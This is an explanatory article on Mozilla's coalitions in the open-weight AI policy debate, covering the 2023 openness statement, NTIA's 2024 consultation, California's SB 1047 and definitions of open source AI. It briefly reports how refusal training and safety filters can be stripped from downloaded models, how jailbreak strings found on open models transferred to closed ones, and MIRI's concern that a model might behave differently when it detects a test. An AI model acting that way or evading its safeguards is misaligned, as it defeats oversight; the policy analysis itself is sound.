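# Mozilla's allies and opponents in the debate over open and closed AI models

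## Mozilla, model weights and the 2023 statement on openness and safety

Mozilla is the group of non-profit and commercial organisations behind the Firefox web browser. Since 2023 it has organised or joined coalitions that oppose restrictions on publishing the weights of AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and hardware. Meta, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and many civil society organisations have sided with Mozilla at various times, though not always for the same reasons. Its opponents have included some of the companies that train the most capable models, and researchers who fear what people might do with such models once anyone can download them. The first of these coalitions formed around Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which appeared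 on 31 October 2023. The debate was still going on in July 2026, when Mozilla signed a letter on open weights and American leadership in AI.

### Why a browser maker took a side

The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit founded in 2003, wholly owns Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox. Muhlheim and Plohman, in *Financing an Open Internet*, describe three further organisations under the Mozilla name: MZLA, which makes the email program Thunderbird; Mozilla Ventures, a $35 million fund that has backed start-ups since 2022; and Mozilla.ai, which opened in March 2023 with a $30 million commitment to make open source AI popular with developers. In 2023 the Foundation received $7.8 million in donations and grants and $18.6 million in royalties from Mozilla's own companies. Most of the group's revenue comes from deals with search engines. Google is the most important of these, according to gHacks'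 *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024). Mozilla now reports about $1.4 billion in reserves, and planned to put roughly a fifth of some $650 million in 2026 spending into open source AI.

Mozilla gets most of its money from Google, which owns the frontier lab Google DeepMind, but it also invests in companies that will do better if open models do. It wants to depend less on its search deals, and Mozilla (2025) lists revenue from outside search among its measures of success. Mozilla therefore has a financial interest in the debate, though it hardly speaks for Google.

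Mozilla's own explanation goes back to the late 1990s, when Microsoft came close to monopolising the browser market and Mozilla built an open source competitor. Surman and Draief (2023) warned in *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers* that the large technology companies were using the new wave of AI to tighten their hold on cloud computing. Mark Surman was president of the Mozilla Foundation and Moez Draief the incoming head of Mozilla.ai, so the article was also a launch announcement. Surman, Bdeir and colleagues later sharpened Mozilla's charge in *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, writing that newer AI companies with big-tech money behind them were citing security risks while lobbying for limits on who could build or use the most powerful systems.

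### What a release of weights makes irreversible

A model has several parts, and a developer can publish some and keep others. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the architecture (the code that fixes the model's structure), the weights, the training code, and the inference code that runs the finished model. Inference code is easy to write, and a chatbot can do it. Anyone who has the architecture and the weights can therefore run the model, and can also fine-tune it by training it further on data they choose. The weights are also expensive to produce. In 2023 the computing power to train a leading model cost between $10 million and $100 million, and the resulting weights usually fitted in a file of under 256 gigabytes.

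An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The Open Source Initiative's later definition of open source AI also requires code and detailed information about the training data. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. In 2023 hardly anyone kept to these distinctions. The two main papers in favour of restriction used "open-source" for any freely downloadable model, whatever its licence, and where "open source" appeared in them or in Mozilla's writing, the dispute was nearly always about the weights.

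Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, because other people can keep and share copies. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later they were on public websites. If a developer later finds a flaw and releases a corrected version, users can keep running the old one, and malicious users have a strong reason to do so.

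People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. Seger and colleagues report that a user could remove the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the model itself, but further fine-tuning can reverse it, and they judged that someone who had taken a graduate-level course in machine learning could do this. Adding a new dangerous ability is harder because it takes a suitable dataset and more computing power. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can inspect the data its customers submit, but it cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines.

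### The case for restriction as its authors put it

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) argued for government control of general-purpose models that might, for instance, let a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. Its 24 authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, from universities and think tanks, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper carried a note that it should not be read as the view of anyone's employer. They did not think any model then in use could do this, but they argued that such abilities can appear without warning, that safeguards fail against determined users, and that models soon spread, through publication, theft or imitation, to people regulators cannot reach.

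Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were building, and enforcement, which might range from voluntary certification to fines to a licence requirement. Mozilla came to object to the licence, which would require a developer to get government permission to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps even to train one. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it would be excessive for the models of 2023. They suggested possibly exempting any model trained with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was probably more than anyone had yet used.

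On weights, they wrote that open-sourcing "can be an important public good", but that the most capable models might need to be held back until developers could show that deployment was safe. They compared this to the embargo that security researchers observe while a company fixes a flaw. In an appendix, they raised the possibility of minimal requirements for releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold computing power, because someone could take a published model and train it past the threshold. Such requirements would have covered models well below the frontier, and developers of open models had some reason to be nervous.

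Seger and her co-authors followed a few months later. Several people worked on both papers, but none of the authors of this one listed a frontier lab as an affiliation. Their central claim was that some highly capable models, probably coming soon, would be too risky to open-source, "at least initially". They denied that existing models had reached that point. Most of what they recommended fell well short of a ban:

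- risk assessments before release, in which testers try fine-tuning the model for harm as an attacker would;
- staged release, or downloads limited to vetted recipients, or special access for researchers;
- standards for releasing each component, which open source communities would help to write;
- legal liability for harms that a developer could have foreseen.

Regulation that set conditions on release, licensing included, was on their list as well, for cases where the stakes were high enough.

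They also disputed the benefits. They conceded that open models give many people access to tools and help them find new applications. But they argued that few outsiders could afford to train a leading model from scratch, while a company that publishes one can add the best outside improvements to its own products and hire from the community that made them. Openness may therefore strengthen a large firm as easily as weaken it. Safety researchers do need the weights to study a model's internals, but in 2023 their methods did not yet work well on the largest models.

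### The statement of 31 October 2023

Mozilla published the statement, which names no opponent, the day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit. Mozilla believed the summit had grown out of a preoccupation with existential risk, and the signatories wanted to reach the governments attending it.

The signatories concede that open models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. But they argue that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. The comparison with proprietary technology is true but does not meet the objection, because a company can cut off a customer who abuses a closed model and can change the model overnight. Seger and her co-authors had based much of their argument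 on that difference, and the statement contains no reply to it. It also does not address how much danger published weights add to what closed models and search engines already make possible, which participants in the policy disputes of 2024 called marginal risk.

The appeal to history is a better argument, since open source software does have a good record. Advocates of restriction agreed about the record but doubted that the analogy to AI models holds. Defenders of ordinary software can usually write a patch once they know of a security hole, whereas flaws in a model take a long time to study and often have no simple fix.

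The evidence then settled little, and both sides cited some of the same research. Computer scientists had used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests. The strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Seger and colleagues took this to show that publishing one model can expose the weaknesses of others. Surman (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to the US Senate, cited the same work as proof that open models make closed ones easier to audit. Both readings are right. The closed models already had the weakness, and the open weights made it easier for both developers and attackers to find. Who gains more depends on how fast a developer can fix such a flaw, and in 2023 nobody had a reliable fix.

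The signatories claim that openness helps people understand AI's risks faster by allowing independent research, increases public scrutiny (partly by helping regulators adopt monitoring tools), and lowers the barriers for new companies that want to build AI responsibly. These claims are modest, and they apply to "a spectrum of approaches", from open source to open science. The signatories don't ask for any particular model's weights to be public. Much of what they want from openness would still be possible under the rules that Anderljung and his co-authors had proposed, which were also meant to give regulators a better view of AI.

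In the sentence that people remembered, the signatories wrote that it is "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight, proprietary control of foundational models is "the only path" to protection from society-scale harm.

Neither of the two restriction papers endorsed that idea. Seger and her co-authors called the choice between fully open and fully closed a false dichotomy, and wrote that they were not arguing for development "behind closed doors". Anderljung and his co-authors did not treat closed control as sufficient either. Under their scheme, a model with severe risks that nobody could mitigate should not be deployed at all, even by its owner. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, came closer to the idea. In remarks that they quote, he wanted a rule that systems above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

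Still, the sentence is fair criticism if read as a complaint about consequences. If a model was dangerous when open but tolerable when closed, the proposals in the restriction papers would have allowed access only under proprietary control, and staff at companies with proprietary models co-wrote one of those papers. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies and that industry might capture the regulator. The signatories had a real worry, but they attributed to their opponents a cruder view than the published papers contain.

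### Who signed

Mozilla counted 1,821 signatures and printed 82 of the names in its main list. People signed as individuals with an affiliation beside their name, so a signature from someone affiliated with Meta does not mean that Meta endorsed the statement. Eight of the 82 gave a Mozilla affiliation, among them Surman and Mitchell Baker.

A second group of signatories worked for companies that publish weights as part of their business. Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau signed from Meta, Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite from Hugging Face, and Arthur Mensch, Cedric O and Charles Gorintin from the French developer Mistral. A licensing regime would have directly threatened these companies' products, as well as the portfolios of some investors who signed, such as Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mozilla was uneasy about some of its fellow signatories. When Surman and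 colleagues later distinguished their own "AI realists" from both "the optimists and the doomers", they linked to Andreessen Horowitz's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its models in full, signed the statement. EleutherAI had less money at stake, but more of its purpose depended on openness. Biderman had also given comments on the paper by Seger and her co-authors, who thanked her for them. This suggests that the two camps were talking to each other and perhaps disagreed less than the statement implies.

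The civil society signatories had different reasons for signing. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Brett Solomon of Access Now, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology belong to organisations that campaign on civil rights, surveillance or corporate power and had no models to sell. Like LeCun, they opposed a few companies controlling AI, though his employer, Meta, is itself a large company. Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative also signed, even though he had publicly rejected Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source only that July, in a dispute that continued after the coalition's first success.

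In the statement, the signatories acknowledge that they hold "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", the question the restriction papers had raised. They agreed that "open, responsible and transparent approaches" would be critical to safety. Someone could sign that and still want some weights withheld, so the list of signatories is good evidence of broad hostility to closed control but poor evidence of what any one of them thought a government should allow.

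### What Mozilla wanted regulated instead

Surman set out Mozilla's own position the following week in *A Third Way on AI* (2023), which he co-wrote. It rejects both "unbridled optimism" and "existential fear" and names three levers: regulation, open markets and open source. It argues that company self-regulation "isn't really governance at all", a point on which Anderljung and his co-authors more or less agreed. But Surman and his co-author considered licensing the wrong remedy. They drew on the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (Narayanan had signed the statement), who argued that licensing large language models would increase concentration and might worsen the risks. Surman and his co-author wanted competition law enforced early, before the established companies could buy or close their rivals as social media platforms had done.

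Mozilla also went further than the statement. The signatories had said that people can abuse proprietary technology too, whereas Mozilla said they were "just as likely" to do so. Its article supports this with internet history but no figures, and the claim does not follow from the signatories' weaker one. Mozilla does concede that open source is no panacea and that companies can twist it to consolidate power. It also welcomed the executive order's instruction to the Commerce Department to collect evidence on both the risks and the benefits of models with widely available weights.

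The Senate submission, dated 8 November, is more specific. Surman told the senators that regulation was necessary and that open source developers should not be exempt from binding rules. He recommended encouraging openness, spreading liability across everyone who builds or deploys a system, passing a federal privacy law, and funding technologies that protect privacy. His example for liability was a mental health company that fine-tunes a lab's model into a chatbot, which then gives a user harmful advice. The company may be at fault, or the lab may have introduced the flaw, and the lab is often better placed to correct it. He was therefore sceptical of proposals to regulate only the final application.

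Open source projects would get proportionate treatment, so that fear of lawsuits would not paralyse small public-interest groups. But Surman distinguished a small non-profit research organisation from a technology giant that publishes its models for commercial reasons. He named no company, though the description fits Meta, two of whose researchers had signed the statement with him eight days earlier.

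Surman distinguished between requiring every project to meet "minimum criteria of responsible release" and "effectively banning" open source over hypothetical harms. This position is closer to that of Seger and her co-authors than one would expect from either side's rhetoric, since standards for release were among their main recommendations. But Surman did not specify the criteria or what should happen to a model that failed them. He described liability in the most detail, though Seger and her colleagues had pointed out that nobody can enforce it before a model is deployed. Unlike a licensing authority, which could refuse permission in advance, a court would rule only after the harm, when the weights were already in circulation.

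## The 2024 disputes over federal policy and California's SB 1047

President Biden's executive order had required the Commerce Department to consult the public on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened the consultation on 21 February 2024 and received 332 comments (NTIA 2024). The signatories of the 2023 statement and their opponents now had to tell a government what it should do about a release of weights, which the signatories had never had to agree on.

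### The letter to the Commerce Department

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, organised a joint letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed it. The signatories were politically mixed and included the National Fair Housing Alliance, Fight for the Future and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets. EleutherAI, the Open Source Initiative and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also signed, but no frontier lab did. Joelle Pineau, who had signed the 2023 statement with Meta as her affiliation, signed this letter with McGill University as her affiliation.

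The signatories argue that open models lower costs for small firms and researchers, and help outsiders check AI systems for discrimination. They ask the government to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models and older tools. They also ask it to address well-defined risks with targeted measures, such as enforcing civil rights law. They concede more than the 2023 signatories did, writing that they "do not claim that openness is always beneficial".

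They most immediately feared export controls on models, which a Commerce Department official had said his department was discussing. They warned that courts might treat published weights as protected speech, as some had treated the source code of encryption software. They cited two such opinions, but the court that issued one of them had withdrawn it.

When it announced the letter, Mozilla (2024) wrote that the closed labs' talk of misuse concealed "a clear agenda to stifle competition", an accusation that was not in the letter its co-signatories had signed. Mozilla also summarised the letter as asking for policy to focus more on applications of AI than on models. This was a change of emphasis from Surman's Senate submission the previous November, in which he had doubted that regulating only the final application would work.

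Mozilla's own longer comment followed on 27 March. It argued that openness spurs competition, advances science and makes independent scrutiny easier, and that ill-conceived restrictions could make the United States lose its lead in AI. Mozilla also promised to answer claims of "unknown unknown" security risks, the argument that a government should hold weights back because nobody can list in advance what people might do with them. Its general rule was that debates about safety and open source AI should centre on marginal risk. That rule is hard to apply to unknown dangers, because nobody can compare dangers that nobody has identified. But Mozilla also warned NTIA that rash decisions "may cause irreparable damage" to open source AI, which means that restriction, like release, might be impossible to undo.

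### How to measure marginal risk

Much of the coalition's case rested on work by researchers at Stanford and Princeton. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, published a response to NTIA by 21 researchers from the two universities and elsewhere. The response is not independent of Mozilla's letter, because seven of the 21 had also signed the letter, and the heads of EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative signed the response while their organisations signed the letter.

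To assess marginal risk by the researchers' method, an analyst describes the threat, lists existing attacks and defences, looks for evidence of the risk an open model adds, considers how far defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainty.

A person with little training who wants to make a biological weapon can find published papers with a search engine, but the search engine will not explain or combine them. A closed model can do both, though it may refuse, and its developer can watch for suspicious requests and close the account. The person could instead download an open model, remove its refusals, and use it with nobody watching. Removing the refusals from one version of Meta's Llama 2 cost less than $200. The open model adds danger only if its answers are more useful than what the person could have found anyway. NTIA concluded that no model of 2024, open or closed, gave more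 help with such weapons than information already on the internet, and the person would still need laboratory skills and equipment.

On that evidence, the marginal risk was close to zero, because the models could provide little dangerous help even without safeguards. That would change once closed models could provide such help. If their safeguards worked reasonably well, an open model of the same ability would be an easier way to get that help, and the marginal risk could rise sharply with a single release.

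The researchers reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons. For six, they found no persuasive evidence of marginal risk, usually because the studies had not compared open models with existing tools or considered how defences would adapt. For the seventh, child sexual abuse imagery, an earlier study had made the full comparison and found a risk that nobody had adequately dealt with. In their own preliminary assessments, the researchers found that the marginal risk was considerable for intimate images made without consent and low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities.

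Mozilla cited this research for the "limited evidence" of new risks and did not mention the exception, which is awkward for both sides. Such images are the best-documented harm from open weights, but the main proposals to control open weights did not cover them. Advocates of restriction wanted to regulate frontier models, and people make these images with far smaller ones.

### What the labs and safety organisations told NTIA

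OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that both open releases and access through a company's service had a place. It had published the weights of several models, and it had tested GPT-4's usefulness for making biological threats and found "no significant marginal risk". Its objection was that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer cut off people who misuse it. OpenAI and Microsoft had detected state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and had ended their access. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. The case illustrates a difference between open and closed models that the 2023 signatories had not addressed, although OpenAI did not show how much harm it had prevented, and the hackers could still try an open model.

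OpenAI wanted developers to assess the catastrophic risks of any model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whether or not they planned to publish its weights. If they planned to publish them, the tests should include a reasonable range of malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI would have exempted cheaper models because the cost of testing could discourage smaller developers. If a model proved dangerous to publish, OpenAI thought society might have to strengthen its defences before release, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

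On the same day as Mozilla's letter, Anthropic published *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), a policy post that was not a submission to NTIA. The company called the vast majority of existing systems, "perhaps even all of them", safe to release openly. It doubted that this would hold for frontier models, and wanted trusted third parties to apply the same tests to open and closed models. A developer planning to publish the weights of a model capable of serious misuse would have to make its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, which nobody knew how to do. Tests applied equally to all models could therefore keep only open ones off the market. Anthropic admitted that it was "not an impartial actor" and that rules on open models were prone to capture by large companies. In 2026 it said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

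Neither company asked for such a ban in March 2024. Mozilla alleged an agenda to stifle competition. Costly testing rules may have that effect, but these two documents contain little evidence that it was the motive.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI more capable than humans, took a stricter position. MIRI (2024) thought that current models probably could not cause a catastrophe, and that outside research was a good reason to make them more open. But it wanted NTIA to set a precedent that developers may publish weights only when they can be confident that the weights will not cause significant harm. It thought no evaluation at the time could give that confidence, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, and a model might behave differently when it detects a test. MIRI also thought that models could be more useful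 to attackers than search engines, since they combine information and adapt it to the reader. It proposed government-funded access under controlled conditions for researchers who need to study a model's internals.

Mozilla's coalition wanted evidence of added risk before a restriction, while MIRI wanted evidence of safety before a release. When evidence is scarce, the coalition's rule favors release and MIRI's favors restriction. Most of the dispute over "unknown unknowns" is about which side should have to produce the evidence. The coalition's rule works if a harmful release does limited damage and people learn from it. It works much less well if one release could contribute to a pandemic. MIRI's rule has no obvious stopping point, since a developer could never prove that a model lacks every dangerous ability.

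The Center for AI Policy made the plainest call for restriction in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), asking the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. On the other side, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, EleutherAI considered restrictions costly and of comparatively little benefit, while Meta asked for common standards of risk assessment and argued that widely available American models served the national interest. Hugging Face wanted standards for best practice and safety by design. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, wanted regulation to follow independent research on marginal risk.

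### NTIA's finding

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, recommends that the government not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time". The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they would never be appropriate. It wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act if a risk crossed its threshold. The government could then restrict weights or take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials.

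NTIA gave an example about weapons in a table. If someone with a specialised master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, NTIA said, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials.

The agency used marginal risk as its method and added a comparison with open models already in circulation, since a new restriction does little about abilities that people have already downloaded. To keep each release from being used to justify the next, it also wrote that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to distribute another.

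NTIA acknowledged that evidence to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release, and that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks. Its plan therefore depended on what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability's appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open one. The Center for AI Policy put this lag at about a year and a half, and MIRI at roughly two years. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers 2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag. Stability AI thought it was shrinking. In the same month as NTIA's report, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which in Meta's tests was competitive with GPT-4, a closed model 16 months older, so the government had little time to build its monitoring capacity.

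Mozilla welcomed the report, which gave the coalition what it had asked for, though only for the time being. In *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, Mozilla quoted both halves of the finding, supported more federal research and expertise, and praised the agency for focusing its analysis on marginal risk.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Meanwhile, California's legislature was considering a binding law. In early 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. By the summer it covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. From 2027 a state body could change the computing threshold, but the cost condition would remain.

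Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, and test for "critical harms" before release. The bill's examples included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down. This alarmed people who publish weights, because they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener had amended the bill in the spring to limit this requirement to copies under the developer's control.

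Under SB 1047, a model's original developer remained responsible for guarding against critical harms from copies that other people had modified slightly. But anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model and took on a developer's duties.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener on 8 August. A week later, a committee of the state Assembly approved substantial amendments, several of which Anthropic had requested.

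| | Version of 8 August | Version that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid that risk |
| State body | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency |
| Fine-tuned copies | Duties pass to anyone who uses 3 × 10^25 operations | Duties pass only if the fine-tuning also costs over $10 million |
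| False statements to the state | Risk of prosecution for perjury | No perjury provision |
| Civil penalties | Attorney General could seek them before any harm | Only after harm, or with an imminent threat to public safety |

### The objections and the replies

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported SB 1047's aims and praised CalCompute, its plan for a public computing cluster. Their first complaint was that "reasonable assurance" was too vague, since the bill specified only that it did not mean certainty. Wiener responded by amending the standard to "reasonable care", which courts have long applied in negligence cases. This addressed much of the complaint, though no court had yet decided what reasonable care means for someone who publishes model weights.

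They also argued that developers could not certify what users would do, just as the maker of a word processor cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Wiener and the bill's sponsors replied that developers would answer for failing to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe, not for every misuse. They added that people could already sue developers under ordinary tort law, and that the large labs had publicly promised to do this kind of testing. The ransom note is a poor comparison, because a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities. The bill that passed even included a marginal risk test, which excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

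The three organisations had a stronger argument about modified copies. A developer would have had to identify tests that gave adequate assurance about models other people had not yet made. OpenAI had told NTIA that developers should test a reasonable range of modifications, so the task was not unreasonable, but nobody could say how wide that range should be. The rule posed a greater risk to companies that published weights, because they could not supervise fine-tuning as the owner of a closed model could.

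They also objected to the state's power over the computing threshold. They predicted that start-ups and universities would soon train models above 10^26 operations, and wanted the law to require regular updates to the threshold as models proved safe. Wiener replied that the $100 million condition, which no regulator could lower, excluded nearly all start-ups and universities. He was right about models they trained themselves. The bill also provided for annual revision of the threshold, but it did not require the state to raise it when earlier models had done no harm.

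Finally, the letter called for a broader definition of an open source model, since many developers publish weights with legal or technical limits on their use. However, the bill's main duties did not depend on that definition, because they applied to any model above the thresholds, open or closed.

After the legislature passed the bill on 29 August, Mozilla appealed to Governor Gavin Newsom on its own. It acknowledged "many of the positive changes" and singled out only one provision, the Board's control over the threshold. But it now made a broader charge, that the bill would help concentrate AI in a few large companies and make it "less safe — not more". The Board's power to update one number, which applied alongside a cost condition, is weak support for that claim. Mozilla would have made a better case if it had kept to the liability for modified copies.

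### Who stood where

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a safety research group, sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Newsom to sign it. Civil society, much of which had sided with Mozilla in March, was therefore no longer united.

AI labs also split over the bill. Anthropic asked for changes in July, got many of them, and told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that a state law could drive talent out of California. Five months earlier, it had recommended pre-release testing for very expensive models, which was close to what Wiener proposed, so it objected mainly to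 state regulation and to making the testing mandatory.

Meta opposed the bill because it feared liability for open releases. The AI Alliance also issued a statement opposing it, arguing that it would slow innovation and harm open source. Mozilla was therefore on the same side as Meta, and also as OpenAI, whose closed models it had criticised for a year. OpenAI's opposition counts against the belief of some of the bill's critics that it was meant to protect the closed labs from competition.

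### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

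Some of Newsom's reasons for the veto resemble Mozilla's arguments. Mozilla and its partners had asked for rules that reflected the impact on end users, and in the March letter for measures of risk that did not rest solely on computing power. The veto was the result Mozilla wanted, but Newsom did not base it on harm to open source. Mozilla could not safely adopt his first reason, since a law that covered small models because they might be dangerous would reach far more open source developers than SB 1047 would have.

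Newsom then asked a group of academics to advise on frontier AI, and their work informed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. Developers with revenues of more than $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law protects whistleblowers, but it does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, and it has no general requirement to guard against harm from copies modified by others. Anthropic endorsed it. Mozilla seems to have taken no public position on SB 53, which left out most of what Mozilla had opposed in 2024.

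## Mozilla's partners and the argument over what counts as open, 2024 to 2026

The signatories of the 2023 statement agreed that openness was good for AI safety, but not on how to define it. Mozilla tried to settle the definition by getting some of them to work together. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Policy Readout*, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held the Columbia Convening on 29 February 2024, a workshop for more than 40 people from AI companies, non-profit labs and civil society groups.

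### A framework without requirements

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sets out the result. Yann LeCun of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative were both co-authors, although their organisations were then arguing over whether Meta's Llama models were open source. They could write it together because the framework describes ways of being open and deliberately sets no requirements.

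The framework divides a model into datasets, code and weights. The datasets include the text for the main training run, smaller collections for fine-tuning, and test questions. The code includes programs for cleaning the data, training the model and running it. The weights include the finished model and any checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. A working product also needs underlying hardware and software, and an interface to the model. Documentation, licences and safeguards are attributes that any of these components can have.

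A developer can open each component of a model to a different degree, and different users need different components. Researchers need the training data to check it for bias or hate speech, and the checkpoints to study how a model changes as it learns. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers can manage with the finished weights and a suitable licence.

Basdevant and colleagues sort earlier proposals into gradients, numerical scores and yes-or-no tests. EleutherAI had objected to scores because they can turn transparency into a goal in itself rather than a way to make developers accountable. Mozilla prefers the gradient. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published a new version of the framework in 2026. Surman complained in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* that much of the policy debate "treats open source AI as a monolith". *Untangling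 AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) would replace the usual term with "open spectrum AI". A gradient describes a release better than a label does, but a law has to impose its duties at some point on the gradient, and the framework doesn't help legislators choose that point.

### Llama 2 and OLMo, layer by layer

Two releases show how the framework works. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, published the first OLMo models in February 2024.

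| Layer | Llama 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Meta kept the training data private | The full training dataset |
| Code | Code for running the model, but not for the original training | Code for training and evaluation |
| Weights | Finished models | Finished models and more than 500 checkpoints |
| Documentation | A long technical paper | A technical paper and the training logs |
| Licence | Meta's own, with limits on who may use the model and for what | A standard open source licence for code and weights |

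Llama 2 has open weights, partly open code and documentation, and closed training data. OLMo is open in all four. The difference matters a lot to a scientist who wants to know whether a model picked up a stereotype from its training text, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to misuse the model, because anyone can download and fine-tune either model's weights.

In response to the worry about misuse, Basdevant and colleagues argue that safety depends on the whole system and its surroundings, so nobody can assess it by looking at the model alone. This is right for many harms. A model cannot determine whether a person who asks it to write an email from a bank works there, but an email provider can detect the same message going out to thousands of strangers.

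The argument is weaker for other harms. In an appendix, Basdevant and colleagues acknowledge research showing that current alignment methods are "worthless" as a safeguard once the weights are public. A hospital that installs an open model can add filters, keep logs and restrict access. Someone who downloads the same model to cause harm also builds the system around it and will leave out those safeguards. Other people control the remaining defences, such as an email provider's spam filter or a laboratory supplier's checks on its customers. The system view is a good reason to strengthen those defences, but it does not show that publishing weights is safe where they are weak.

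### Meta and the open source label

The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open source software since the 1990s, objected to Llama 2's licence first. Open source licences may not restrict who uses the software or for what purpose. Meta's licence forbade certain uses, barred people from using Llama's output to improve rival language models, and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

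In October 2024 the Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Under the definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system, and the developer must publish the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not publish the data itself. OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia models passed the Initiative's own checks. Llama 2, which falls short on both the licence and the data, failed, as did a model from Mistral, later a Mozilla partner.

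Meta replied that no single definition of open source AI existed. Mozilla supported the Open Source Initiative's definition, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which people from both Mozilla and Meta helped write, credited that definition with clarifying the boundaries. EleutherAI was not on Meta's side either. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, had argued in December 2023 that custom licences like Meta's harm the open source ecosystem. The Initiative's *Exploring openness in AI* welcomed the Columbia framework as a contribution to its own work, so Mozilla was able to support both a strict definition and a framework without one. The two are compatible, although the framework lets a company call its model "open" in some respect even if the model does not meet the definition.

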